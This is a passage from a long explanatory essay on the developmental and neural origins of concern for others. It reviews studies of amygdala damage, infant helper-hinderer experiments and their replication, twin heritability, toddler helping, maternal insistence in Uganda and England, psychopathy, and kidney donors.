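Kalenscher and colleagues suggest that the basolateral amygdala adjusts generosity to how close the giver feels to the recipient, but isn't needed for generosity itself. Other evidence makes it hard to say whether it raises or lowers generosity. *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage* reports that people with similar damage invested nearly twice as much money in strangers as healthy people did in a trust game. In this game, one player hands over money, the money grows, and the other player decides how much to return. The paper's explanation is that the damage interferes with calculation and makes people decide more impulsively. That might explain overgenerosity in a trust game, where there is a risk to calculate, but it doesn't obviously explain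 why patients would be stingy when they simply divide a sum of money. There were so few patients that individual differences could account for much of the conflict.

Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, studied a larger group of patients, though their damage was on only one side. Before seeing each photograph of a child, people chose whether to concentrate on the child's feelings or describe the child's appearance. The patients chose feelings 43% of the time, compared with 39% for people with damage elsewhere and 52% for healthy people, and the differences were not reliable. The researchers had expected the patients to choose feelings more often. The intact amygdala on the other side may have compensated, and choosing to think about a child's feelings is much less demanding than helping a child.

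Scheffer and colleagues also describe SM, a woman with amygdala damage on both sides. She once gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger, although she was poor, and she walked several miles through a thunderstorm to comfort a friend. A person can therefore be extremely generous even with a badly damaged amygdala, whatever the amygdala normally contributes to generosity.

People without brain damage also differ widely in social discounting. Nero, Dressel and colleagues (2025), in *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*, found that generosity fell more steeply with social distance in 288 adults with very high psychopathy scores than in 427 others. People who donate a kidney to a stranger are at the other extreme, and their generosity falls off very little. Rhoads and colleagues, in *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists'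 generosity for socially distant others*, describe two possible reasons. Donors may work to overcome their selfishness, with help from a region involved in understanding other minds, or they may simply value strangers more, through areas such as the anterior cingulate cortex and the amygdala. Kalenscher's results fit the second explanation better, since damage to one of these areas made people less generous to strangers.

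### Stimulating the brain

Brain damage is permanent, and the rest of the brain has often had years to adapt by the time anyone studies it. Stimulation avoids this problem because researchers can alter a healthy person's brain activity for a few minutes and compare that person's choices with and without stimulation. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy* concludes that stimulation experiments, scans and studies of brain damage agree on the broad point that the different parts of empathy depend on partly separate circuits that influence each other.

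Stimulation through the skull works best near the surface of the brain, and the amygdala and the underside of the frontal lobes are much harder to reach. Implanted electrodes can stimulate deeper regions. Chen and Macosko's examples of electrical stimulation in people included a case of extreme generosity, which suggests that deep regions can influence giving. But someone who suddenly gives everything away may be elated or reckless rather than concerned about others.

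### Why adult brains can't reveal where concern came from

In a press release by Claussen, Kalenscher says that brain mechanisms shape social decisions, as well as upbringing and culture. This is true, but the two aren't alternatives, because upbringing can affect a person's later decisions only by changing the brain. When an injury takes away an ability, it shows which region the ability depended on, but not how that region came to support it. For example, damage to one small region can leave an adult unable to read, though nobody thinks babies are born with a circuit for reading.

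Most of these experiments also used money. The ability to recognise a dollar sign or a row of credits on a screen can't be innate, so even the brain's response to a person's own winnings is largely learned. Its response to a stranger's winnings must involve at least as much learning, about money and about who is receiving it. An inborn circuit for sympathy might still make the stranger's good fortune rewarding once the person understands it, but years of sharing in other people's good moods might do the same. Either could produce the same activity in an adult's ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

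Some of these responses change with experience. When the women in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues learned from another observer's reactions to pain, communication changed between a region involved in understanding others and both the anterior insula and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. But this learning adjusted an existing response, so the experiment provides little evidence about where that response came from.

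*Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning* used the symbol game with people aged 9 to 21. Participants learned about as well for others as for themselves only from mid-adolescence onward. Prediction errors for their own rewards, in the ventral striatum, were similar at every age, but those for another person's rewards, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, were stronger in older participants. The strength of these prediction errors for others was also related to how well participants understood other people's feelings.

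We would expect this if children have to understand other minds before other people's outcomes can acquire much value, but also if an inborn system matured slowly, as the systems behind puberty do. Even the youngest participants had spent nine years with parents, friends and teachers who rewarded them for being kind, so we can't tell from the game which explanation is right.

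## How concern and helping develop in the first years

Babies have had far less time than nine-year-olds to learn that kindness is rewarded. If concern for others is largely inborn, it should appear early and with little teaching, so psychologists have looked for signs of it in younger and younger children.

### Helpers and hinderers on a hill

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom put on a show for babies aged 6 and 10 months in which a wooden shape with eyes tried to climb a hill and kept slipping back. In some scenes a second shape pushed the climber up from below, and in others a third shape pushed it down from above. The babies watched until they began to lose interest. An experimenter then offered them the helper and the hinderer, and all 12 of the younger babies and 14 of the 16 older ones reached for the helper.

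According to *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, babies also chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer. The babies had nothing to gain from the climber's success, and Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom concluded that the ability to judge others by how they treat third parties is innate. But a baby can like a helper without caring about the climber. Liking helpers would matter mainly because it would draw babies towards people who might be kind to them and whom they could learn kindness from.

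The climber bounced up and down after the helper got it to the top, and *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* suggests that babies may simply like whatever goes with bouncing. Hamlin (2015) tested this idea against a social explanation in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* and found that babies preferred the helper when the climber had been looking towards the top of the hill. Without that look, babies may not have realised that the climber wanted to get there, so the push would not have looked like help.

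Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the result. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice failed to reproduce a similar experiment in which 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen a puppet that helped another open a box. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, ran the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. With so few infants, this isn't strong evidence against a modest preference. If 60% of all infants favoured helpers, 16 or fewer in a sample of 32 would still choose the helper about one time in six.

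In a much larger attempt, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025), 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 of them in the analysis. All the laboratories followed the same plan, registered in advance. Some babies saw the climber, and others saw the same pushes applied to an inanimate object. In the first group 49% chose the helper, and in the second 56% chose the character that pushed the object up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. If about half of the babies were in each group, a true preference of 60% would produce a result as low as 49% less than once in a thousand attempts.

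The original report of these results included a finding that babies who had watched until they lost interest were more likely than the rest to choose the helper or, in the group shown an inanimate object, the character that pushed it up. One could have argued from this that babies who had taken in the show did prefer the helper. A correction by Lucca and colleagues (2025) removed the finding because the effect had come from the babies who watched the inanimate object. There was no reliable effect across the two groups, and the study's conclusions did not change.

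Hamlin was the senior author of the replication, so its result can't be attributed to researchers hostile to the original finding. In PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?*, Michael Frank, who founded the consortium that ran the replication, warns against jumping to the conclusion that the 2007 finding was wrong. Lucca and colleagues say the preference may be weaker than earlier work suggested, develop later, or not exist.

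Hamlin and her colleagues still think that babies prefer helpers. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) acknowledge that some studies failed to find this preference, but argue that it remains when researchers pool all the studies and that it has appeared with puppets, people and animated shapes. Pooling can't fully answer the objection, though, because small studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. One large study planned in advance is better evidence about the hill experiment than an average of many small ones.

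Woo and colleagues also ran new experiments over video calls, with a different show. A puppet lost its ball, and another puppet either gave it back or took it away. Eleven-month-olds looked longer at the puppet that always gave it back. When one of the puppets acted out of character in one of its five scenes, it was unclear whether babies still had this preference, and when that scene came first, the preference disappeared. Real parents and siblings are much less consistent than these puppets, so even if babies prefer perfect helpers, they may not be able to use that preference to judge the people they live with.

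### Newborns watching grey balls

The youngest babies in this research were five days old. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) showed newborns two films side by side for two minutes and measured how long they looked at each. The characters were faceless grey balls. In one experiment, a ball moved towards another ball in one film and away from it in the other. In the next, a ball tried to get up a slope, and a second ball pushed it to the top in one film and down to the bottom in the other. For comparison, other newborns saw the second ball make the same movements while the first lay still, like an object.

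| What the newborns saw | Seconds looking at approach or helping | Seconds looking at avoidance or hindering |
|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance, both balls move by themselves | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| The same, first ball lies still | 30.6 | 30.8 |
| Helping and hindering, both balls move by themselves | 45.6 | 30.1 |
| The same, first ball lies still | 31.6 | 37.5 |
| Helping and hindering, repeated with new babies | 45.2 | 28.2 |

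Each row comes from only 18 babies. In each of the three groups that saw two self-moving balls, 14 of the 18 babies looked longer at the friendlier film. The last experiment had no comparison group, because Geraci changed universities and lost access to newborns.

Hamlin, who also worked on this study, points out in UBC Psychology's *Kindness counts* that five-day-olds sleep most of the time and can't see far, so they are unlikely to have learned the difference by watching people help each other. That seems right, but noticing a difference between two films requires much less than understanding help. The helping ball continues a movement that the first ball began, while the hindering ball reverses it. Geraci and colleagues accept that infants may favour characters that go along with others' actions, without judging whether those actions are good. Genes could build a detector for that kind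 of motion in the way Turner allows, since the detector would not require a concept of another person's goals.

Chicks may have similar detectors. Geraci and colleagues describe experiments in which newly hatched chicks with no relevant visual experience approached moving figures that faced each other more than figures that were back to back. There is also some evidence that chicks avoid an aggressor more than its victim, though this doesn't show that they are concerned for the victim.

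The newborn results seem to conflict with the large replication, in which babies several months older showed no preference. But the newborns were measured by where they looked, and a newborn may look at a film without liking anything in it, whereas the older babies had to reach for one of two toys. The newborn result also may not hold up in a larger sample. If it does hold up, the bias most likely directs babies' attention to people who are interacting, which would give babies more chances to learn about them.

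### Concern for someone who is hurt

Concern is easier to study when somebody seems to be in pain. Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and her colleagues developed the usual method, in which the child's mother or an experimenter pretends to bump a knee or trap a finger while a camera films the child. Observers then rate several reactions separately, so that contagious crying doesn't count as concern. A sad or worried look at the victim, or a sympathetic tone of voice, counts as concern. Looking from the knee to the face, or asking "hurt?", counts as trying to understand what has happened. Whimpering or running to be picked up counts as the child's own distress, and patting the victim or fetching a toy counts as prosocial behaviour.

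Maayan Davidov and colleagues have challenged the traditional view, which Hoffman broadly shared, that babies begin with contagion and can feel real concern only once they clearly distinguish themselves from other people, in the second year. Davidov, Ronit Roth-Hanania and Zahn-Waxler followed 37 babies from 8 to 16 months and reported in 2011 that they showed moderate concern before their first birthday but rarely did anything to help the victim until the second year. In 2021, Davidov's group reported looks of concern at three months. Geraci and colleagues note that such early concern predicts later prosocial behaviour.

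The delay before babies start comforting people is only weak evidence against early concern. A baby of eight months may care that its mother is hurt but not know how to help, and it can't yet walk over to her. A worried look at three months is harder to interpret. A furrowed brow could express concern, puzzlement or an effort to make sense of a strange noise. The baby could also be copying its mother's expression, which it has had three months of face-to-face games to learn.

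A link with later behaviour doesn't establish what the look means either, because a lively interest in people could produce both the look and the behaviour. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, a study of more than 300 Welsh families, gives this possibility some support. Parents and others who knew the children well described fairly stable differences in kindness across the second and third years. But when the researchers held birthday parties for children who didn't know each other, the one-year-olds who were most prosocial also tended to be the most aggressive, and the same was true at two and a half. Both kinds of behaviour seemed to reflect how sociable the children were. In the reports, kindness and aggression were unrelated at 18 months, but by the age of three the kinder children were less aggressive.

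### Twins

Twin studies give a rough idea of how much genes and families contribute to the differences between children. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. Both kinds usually share a home. In the simplest model, the correlation between twins is

identical twins: G + S

fraternal twins: ½G + S

G is the share of the differences between children that comes from genes, and S is the share that comes from whatever makes children in one family alike, such as the parents' general style. Subtracting the fraternal twins' correlation from the identical twins' correlation leaves half of G, so researchers can estimate G by doubling the result. The remaining differences come from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

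Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006) applied a fuller version of this model to parents' ratings of prosocial behaviour in 9,319 pairs of British twins. The first two columns of figures below show their average estimates, and the last two show the correlations that these estimates imply under the simple model.

| Age | Genes (G) | Shared environment (S) | Identical twins | Fraternal twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
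| 2 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

At two, the family a child grew up in seemed to matter more than the child's genes. By seven, the family's effect had almost vanished, and the results from teachers' ratings at that age were much the same. Some of the early family effect may come from how parents rate their children, because the same parent rated both twins, and a parent who sees the best in children will rate both highly. Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues (2008) avoided this by filming 409 pairs of twins between 14 and 36 months as they reacted to adults who pretended to be hurt. They too found that the influence of genes grew with age while the influence of the shared environment shrank.

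These figures describe differences between children, not how children come to care about others at all, so they don't show that parents stop mattering or that concern for others is mostly inborn. If every baby learns to value other people because smiling adults feed and hold it, that experience might be essential, yet it would add nothing to S because no family in the sample lacks it. Genes could also make one child kinder than another indirectly, by making her less shy with strangers. The twin results do count against the claim that children in ordinary families differ in kindness at seven mainly because their parents brought them up differently.

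### Toddlers who pick things up

When a toddler hands back a dropped spoon, psychologists call it *instrumental helping*, which means helping someone complete an action. In a 2006 study that made this behaviour famous, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello gave 24 children aged 18 months several chances to help an unfamiliar man, such as when he dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing or couldn't open a cabinet because his arms were full. He didn't ask for help or thank anyone, and 22 of the 24 children helped at least once. They helped less in matched scenes where he showed no interest in getting the object back, so they weren't just tidying up.

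Warneken and Tomasello took this as a sign that humans are naturally altruistic. Hammond and Brownell (2018), in *Happily Unhelpful*, object that most toddlers aren't very good helpers. In most of the 2006 experiment's tasks, fewer than half of the children helped. In another study, no infants helped an experimenter who seemed to have hurt a knee, although some helped with other things. Children may not always act on an inborn motive, just as hungry children sometimes refuse food. But a child who picks up pegs and ignores an injured person doesn't seem to be responding mainly to how badly someone needs help.

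*Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* (Paulus, 2019) tested whether young children prefer to help the person in greater need. In one task, two women each sat behind a xylophone, with a single drumstick halfway between them. One woman had other drumsticks beside her and the other had none. Both reached for the stick, knocked it to the floor and looked equally disappointed. A child who cared about need should have given it to the woman with none. Paulus used six tasks of this kind with children aged about one and a half and three and a half.

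The older children helped the woman in need 88 times and the other woman 62 times. The younger children helped the woman in need 30 times and the other woman 40 times, which was not a reliable difference, and more than half of them never helped. The younger children looked at both women in nearly every trial, so inattention doesn't explain the result. But working out who needs a drumstick more may be difficult at that age. A toddler who wanted to help but noticed only that two people were reaching for something would have to choose more or less at random.

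Paulus favours an account he developed with Audun Dahl, in which toddlers first help because they like joining in with people or like to see actions completed. Towards the end of the second year, genuine concern begins to motivate them. By three or four, they also think about what people ought to do for someone in need. If Davidov is right about looks of concern in the first year, concern may begin much earlier than Paulus and Dahl propose, but take a long time to affect what children do when somebody drops a peg.

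#### Pupils that relax when help arrives

Robert Hepach and colleagues studied toddlers' motives for helping by measuring their pupils, which widen with arousal as well as in darkness. In a 2012 experiment, two-year-olds watched an adult who needed help. Some could help, some saw another person help, and some saw no help arrive. The children's pupils stayed wider when nobody helped. Their pupils narrowed about as much when someone else helped as when the children did, so the children seemed to want the adult to get help, whoever gave it.

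This is hard to reconcile with the idea that toddlers help only to get credit or praise. Paulus reports an objection by Pletti, Scheel and Paulus that a desire to interact with people or to comply with requests explains the pupil studies better. But if the children in this experiment wanted to interact, I would expect them to be dissatisfied when somebody else stepped in. A liking for completed actions is a stronger alternative explanation. A child who is bothered by a half-finished tower will relax when anyone finishes it, and we can't tell from a change in pupil size whether the child felt that relief or sympathy for the builder.

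### Rewards, praise and the pleasure of giving

In a study reported in 2008, when 20-month-olds helped, Warneken and Tomasello responded with a material reward, praise or no particular response. They then gave all the children further chances to help. Those who had received material rewards helped less than the others, while praise made no difference. If the toddlers had been helping in order to get something for themselves, a reward should have made them help more.

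The one-line learning rule doesn't predict this drop. A reward should raise the learned value of helping, and when the rewards stop, extinction should lower it towards where it began, not below it. Warneken and Tomasello explained the drop as *overjustification*, in which a child who gets a toy for helping comes to see helping as a way to get toys and loses interest when there are none. Disappointment, like that of the newborns whose sugar water stopped, might also explain it. A toddler who expects a toy and doesn't get one may not feel like helping.

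Warneken and Tomasello concluded that toddlers have an intrinsic motive to help, meaning that they help for its own sake, but an intrinsic motive need not be inborn. In the best-known demonstration of overjustification, nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens drew less after an adult promised them a prize for drawing and gave it to them. Their liking for the pens was presumably not inborn. If a toddler had learned to enjoy other people's happiness, a reward could undermine that motive in the same way.

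Rewards can also increase helping, depending on when the child hears about them. In Hao and Du's (2021) *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations*, an experimenter told 477 Chinese children aged three to five about a sick child in hospital who liked a card game. Somebody first had to sort 80 mixed cards into two boxes. The experimenter told some of the children that the sick child was very miserable, some that it is right to help others, some that teachers praise children who help, and some that they would get stickers for helping. The rest heard none of these. She then left the room for two minutes, and the children could sort cards or play with toys.

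Each of the four messages led children to sort more cards. Mentioning misery seemed to have a much larger effect than mentioning rules or praise. It accounted for about 40% of the variation in the number of cards, compared with about 15% for each of the other two, and its effect was largest in the five-year-olds. But an adult who says a child is miserable is also hinting at what she would like done, and some children may have sorted cards to please her. Hao and Du suggest that the promise of stickers worked because it came before the children had done anything, so it gave them no reason to reinterpret help they had already given.

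Even at two or three, then, a child can have both selfish and unselfish motives for the same act, and children's enjoyment of giving is another sign of this. Lara Aknin, Kiley Hamlin and Elizabeth Dunn (2012) gave toddlers under two some treats and introduced them to a puppet that liked treats. Observers rated the toddlers as looking happier when they gave treats to the puppet than when they received treats themselves. The toddlers looked happiest when they gave away one of their own treats rather than one the experimenter had found. Aknin and colleagues (2015) reported that young children in a rural community in Vanuatu also looked happier giving treats than getting them, and Song and colleagues (2020) found that Dutch and Chinese children showed signs of happiness after kind acts.

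Giving therefore seems to be rewarding from very early on, in several cultures, roughly as the women's brain responses to their own gifts suggested it is for adults. But the puppet visibly enjoyed its treats, so toddlers would enjoy feeding it if they had learned to like other people's pleasure, or if they had an inborn sympathy circuit of the kind Byrnes proposes. Their greater happiness after giving away their own treat is harder to explain, since the puppet got a treat either way. They may have been proud of themselves, or they may just have enjoyed having a larger part in the game.

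### How families teach children to help

Toddlers often join in household chores without actually helping. Hammond and Brownell surveyed 528 American parents of children aged one to four about nine chores. The average child took part in about four, and 76% of parents said their child's participation was sometimes unhelpful. One mother believed that her 14-month-old, who enjoyed putting things in the rubbish, had thrown away a favourite shoe. Earlier researchers found that parents did chores while their children napped to avoid interference.

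Hammond and Brownell asked parents why their children took part. Praise was the most common answer, followed by fun, spending time with the parent, being asked and caring about other people. Only a few parents mentioned material rewards. Caring became a more common answer after the first year, and by the age of four more than half of parents gave it. Children whose parents thought they helped because they cared also scored higher on a separate questionnaire about kindness. However, the same parents answered both sets of questions, so a parent's belief that their child is caring probably influenced both. Parents may also overrate praise because they can see themselves giving it.

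Dahl and colleagues (2017) tested whether encouragement increases helping in 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months, who had several chances to hand objects to an adult. Half of the infants received encouragement and praise, and the other half did not. Among those under 15 months, the encouraged infants helped twice as often as the others, and they went on helping more for several trials after the encouragement stopped. Encouragement had no effect on the older infants.

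The age difference suggests that praise matters most while helping is still new. The older infants may already have learned from their families what the younger ones were learning in the laboratory. But an experiment of this length can't show whether encouragement makes babies want to help or only teaches them what to do, since a one-year-old may not realise that an outstretched hand means "give me that".

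Playing with an adult can also make young children much more likely to help. Most helping experiments begin with a warm-up in which the adult plays with the child. Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck reported in 2014 that one- and two-year-olds helped a great deal after rolling a ball back and forth with an adult, but helped little when the adult had chatted warmly while playing alongside them with a separate set of toys. Taking turns with one adult also made children more willing to help another. Toddlers may well have a general readiness to help, but these results suggest it depends on whether someone has just treated them as a partner.

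#### Insistent mothers in Uganda and England

In one study, more than 85% of mothers in a Ugandan farming community expected an 18-month-old to help in everyday life, compared with 35% of English mothers. Vreden, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Infants to Help*, later studied 273 infants from the same part of rural Uganda, a Ugandan city and the area around Durham in England. When the infants were 16 months old, each mother had about three minutes to get her child to put a cup, a toy shovel and a sieve into a box, without touching anything herself. Observers rated how seriously and insistently she asked, and how much she pleaded and gave reasons.

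In another task, an experimenter dropped cups and a bottle, reached for them and waited to see whether the child would hand them over. She didn't thank the children, to avoid encouraging them. The researchers repeated this task at 22 months with the 221 children who came back.

At all three sites, children with more insistent mothers put more objects in the box. At both ages, they also handed more dropped objects to the experimenter, though she hadn't asked for anything. Pleading and explaining made no measurable difference in England, the only site where enough mothers used them for the researchers to test. A 16-month-old can't follow much of an explanation, so this result doesn't refute Hoffman's view that explanations help children become considerate.

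Between places, more maternal insistence did not always go with more helping. Rural Ugandan mothers were the most insistent, and their children gave the experimenter the most unprompted help. Mothers in the Ugandan city were also more insistent than English mothers, but their children gave no more unprompted help than English children did. English mothers insisted the least, yet their children were the most likely to do what their own mothers asked. Insistence may predict helping within each place, while other factors, such as familiarity with toys and tidying games, may affect the differences between places.

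Vreden and colleagues only observed mothers' usual behavior, so their study can't show that insistence teaches helping. A mother may insist more with a child who tends to respond, and mothers and children share genes. If insistence does teach helping, reward learning could plausibly explain how, since a child who brings the cup gets a pleased mother and an end to the demands. That would explain why a child obeys its mother, but not so easily why it helps a stranger who demands nothing. Perhaps a child who has learned to value handing things to its mother comes to value handing them to new people too. The child could then be very helpful without yet being concerned about anyone, which is a good reason not to measure concern by whether a child picks up a cup for someone.

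### Why early behaviour can still be learned

The age at which an ability appears is an unreliable guide to whether it is inborn or learned, though people often assume that early abilities are inborn and late ones are learned. Newborns recognise their mother's voice because they heard it in the womb, and babies less than two days old learned that stroking came before sugar. Heyes cites a rate of imitation at which adults would copy a baby's expressions and sounds about 250 times a day, or more than 130,000 times by the age of 18 months. The true number is probably much lower, because older babies spend less time face to face with anyone, but even a tenth of 130,000 would allow a great deal of learning.

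An inborn response can appear late, as paternal care does in male mice, so the late appearance of selective helping in Paulus's experiment doesn't prove that children learn to care about need. The response might be inborn but not appear until a child can work out what somebody needs.

Similar behaviour in different cultures doesn't settle whether concern for others is innate or learned either. Children in Uganda and England grow up with very different expectations about chores, but in both places they have someone who feeds them, holds them and is usually more fun to be with when happy. If these experiences are enough to teach a child to value other people's happiness, nearly every child will learn to do so.

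Changing what children experience is more informative. Researchers can't keep babies from seeing kindness the way they can raise chicks in darkness, so they have to add experiences, as Dahl and colleagues did with praise. A useful experiment would adapt Zhang and Hackel's cartoon study for one-year-olds. Over several weeks, a game the child enjoys would start whenever one puppet was happy. A second puppet would be happy just as often, but at times unrelated to the game. The games would then stop, and both puppets would drop things and look sad. If reward teaches concern, the child should help and comfort the first puppet more, even when another person is offering to play. A child who favors the first puppet only when nobody else is offering to play may just be trying to restart the game.

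## When concern for others does not develop

Researchers can also test the reward accounts on people who seem to have had ordinary experiences and still show little concern. If concern grows from an inborn signal, such as discomfort at another child's crying, then a child with a weak signal should develop little concern, even with kind and patient parents.

### Psychopathy and callous-unemotional traits

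Some children and adolescents have what psychologists call *callous-unemotional traits*. According to *Do Children with High Callous-Unemotional Traits Have Attentional Deficits to Emotional Stimuli?*, these traits are a lack of guilt and remorse, little empathy, shallow emotions and limited concern about doing well in important activities. Some children have them without serious behaviour problems. In children with *conduct disorder*, a diagnosis for severe and persistent aggression or rule-breaking, the traits are associated with worse behaviour that starts earlier and lasts longer.

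*Psychopathy* usually refers to adults who are deceitful, callous and reckless and who repeatedly break the law or harm others. Researchers mostly define it by a score. Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, describe the usual interview, which rates 20 features from 0 to 2, with 30 out of 40 as the common cut-off. Someone who scores 29 hardly differs from someone who scores 31, and two people can reach the same total with different features. Lack of empathy is one of the 20, so calling someone a psychopath doesn't explain why he lacks empathy. Callous-unemotional traits in childhood raise the risk of psychopathic traits later, but they don't determine how a particular child will develop.

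### How a victim's distress could teach

In *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, James Blair proposes that other people's fear and sadness normally act as a punishment. Suppose a boy shoves a girl to get her toy, and she cries. Her distress is unpleasant for him and comes straight after the shove, so he learns to attach a negative value to shoving. He can learn the same thing by watching another child shove someone.

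A smack teaches this less well than the victim's distress, which follows almost every time. Like the father's shouting in the sandpit, a smack depends on a parent being there.

In Blair's account, this learning depends on the amygdala, which fails to support it in people with psychopathy. Blair lists three possible reasons: the amygdala may receive too weak a signal, respond too little to a normal signal, or be poor at forming associations. Blair expected all three to have much the same effect and doubted that anyone would soon be able to tell them apart.

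The one-line learning rule suggests that they could differ in an important way. Suppose the toy is worth 0.5 to the boy, so he will stop shoving once the learned value of shoving falls below −0.5. The table shows that value, which starts at zero, after he has seen a victim's distress 2 or 12 times.

| Child | Unpleasantness of distress | Learning rate | After 2 times | After 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
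| Typical | −1 | 0.3 | −0.51 | −0.99 |
| Weak response | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Slow learning | −1 | 0.06 | −0.12 | −0.52 |

The typical child has learned enough after two episodes. The slow learner needs twelve, so a parent who patiently points out each victim's tears could compensate for the slow learning. The child with a weak response never learns enough, because a learned value can't become more negative than the experience behind it. These numbers are invented, but they show why "even in a good home" is a fair prediction only if the response itself is weak.

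Blair supports the account with evidence from children's moral judgements. From about three and a half, most children say that hitting someone would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, but that whether it is wrong to break a convention, such as by wearing the wrong clothes, depends more on the rules. Children with psychopathic tendencies are less likely to make this distinction, which fits the idea that they have learned what is forbidden but have not come to care about the harm.

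*Modeling Variation in Empathic Sensitivity Using Go/No-Go Social Reinforcement Learning* (O'Connell, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing the learning itself. Its 61 participants played a game in which their choices could lose money for a partner. Those whose choices were less affected by the partner's losses tended to report more antisocial behaviour. However, seeing a partner lose money is very different from seeing a child cry.

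Blair's account is also mainly about not hurting people. A boy who has learned that shoving feels bad has no reason yet to comfort a girl who fell over by herself, or to want her to enjoy her birthday.

### Recognising fear

If distress makes little impression on a child, the child may also be slow to recognise it. *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits* (Díaz-Vázquez, López-Romero and Romero, 2024) reviews the studies that tested this. In an early study by Blair and colleagues, 20 children with psychopathic tendencies made more mistakes recognising fearful faces than 31 other children, and sadness had to be more obvious before they noticed it. They recognised happiness, anger, disgust and surprise as well as the others did. In another study, 22 boys with such tendencies had particular trouble recognising fear in voices.

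Later results are much less consistent. Several studies found no link between callous-unemotional traits and how well people recognise emotions, and in one small study girls with conduct problems and high levels of these traits recognised fear better than other girls. The largest direct test, *Machine learning classification of conduct disorder*, included 478 young people with conduct disorder and 785 without. Those with conduct disorder and high levels of the traits were worse at recognising emotions than those without the disorder, but no specific difficulty with fear or sadness explained the gap.

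This counts against a specific difficulty in recognising distress. It is weaker evidence against Blair's central claim, because a child may correctly label a face as frightened without being bothered by it.

### The amygdala and the rest of the brain

Brain scans should test the response more directly. Berluti, Ploe and Marsh (2023), in *Emotion processing in youths with conduct problems*, pooled 23 fMRI studies of 606 young people with conduct problems and 459 without. The right amygdala responded less to fearful faces and unpleasant pictures in those with conduct problems. But within that group, the analysis found no link between the response and callous-unemotional traits. This is a difficulty for Blair's account, which concerns those traits rather than bad behaviour in general. However, the analysis used each study's average score for the traits, and most of the averages were similar,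 so it could easily have missed a real link.

In adults, the evidence linking psychopathy to particular brain regions is poor. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, reviewed 101 brain-imaging studies of regions including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where damage made patients less willing to work for a stranger. Of 1,573 tests for a link with psychopathy, 85.4% found no significant link. Chance alone would produce a significant result in about 5% of tests, so some of the remaining 14.6% may be real. But the positive results were scattered across the regions, and researchers are more likely to publish a link than the lack of one. Deming and colleagues add that findings on the amygdala are also less consistent than people thought. *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* reports that about two-thirds of findings on brain structure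 in psychopathy were null, even after excluding exploratory studies, and argues that reviews have made the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Laughter that doesn't spread

For *Reduced Laughter Contagion in Boys at Risk for Psychopathy* (2017), O'Nions, Lima and colleagues played recordings of laughter to 93 boys aged 11 to 16. The group included 32 boys with disruptive behaviour and high callous-unemotional traits, 30 with disruptive behaviour and low callous-unemotional traits, and 31 typical boys with neither problem. The boys rated how much each sound made them want to join in, on a seven-point scale. For genuine laughter, the boys with high callous-unemotional traits gave an average rating of 3.3, and the typical boys gave 4.2. The anterior insula also responded less in the boys with high callous-unemotional traits, although they were as good as the others at telling real laughter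 from fake.

This result, which Blair's account of distress doesn't predict, fits better with the idea that children come to care partly because other people's happiness is rewarding. A boy who gets little from shared laughter has less to learn from. But boys with disruptive behaviour and low callous-unemotional traits scored between the other two groups, at 3.5, and did not differ reliably from either. O'Nions and colleagues also point out that causation could run the other way. A boy whom others rarely include in a joke may stop wanting to join in.

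### People who gave a kidney to a stranger

If a weak response to others' fear leaves concern undeveloped, people with an unusually strong response might be unusually generous. In 2014, the psychologist Abigail Marsh and colleagues compared 19 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 20 similar people who had not. The donors' right amygdalas were larger and responded more to fearful faces, the reverse of what some studies had found in psychopathy.

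In a 2018 study by Brethel-Haurwitz, Marsh and colleagues, 25 donors and 27 other people felt painful pressure and also watched a stranger feel it. The anterior insula's responses to the stranger's pain and to the participant's own pain were more alike in donors than in the other participants. This is roughly what we would expect if other people's pain matters more to donors.

The evidence for this symmetry is limited because the groups are small and the scans came after the donation. Years of thinking about others' suffering may make a person respond to it more strongly. SM, the woman who gave away her only winter coat, was very generous despite her amygdala damage. She may have learned to care before the damage became severe, which would be consistent with Blair's account.

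### Fearless, inattentive or not trying

Blair's own evidence suggests that the problem may not be specific to other people. When researchers counted down the seconds to an electric shock, most offenders began to sweat more as it approached. Psychopathic offenders reacted less and later. They are also worse at learning to avoid actions that get them punished. If someone hardly fears a shock to himself, another person's frightened face can bring back little fear. Similarly, rats that had never felt a shock were mostly unmoved when a cagemate was shocked. In Byrnes's model too, low arousal would weaken both sympathy and the wish for approval.

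This general fearlessness is hard to separate from a weak response to distress, because a child with either would learn little from a victim's tears. The laughter result is a problem for a theory based on fear alone, but not for one based on low arousal in general.

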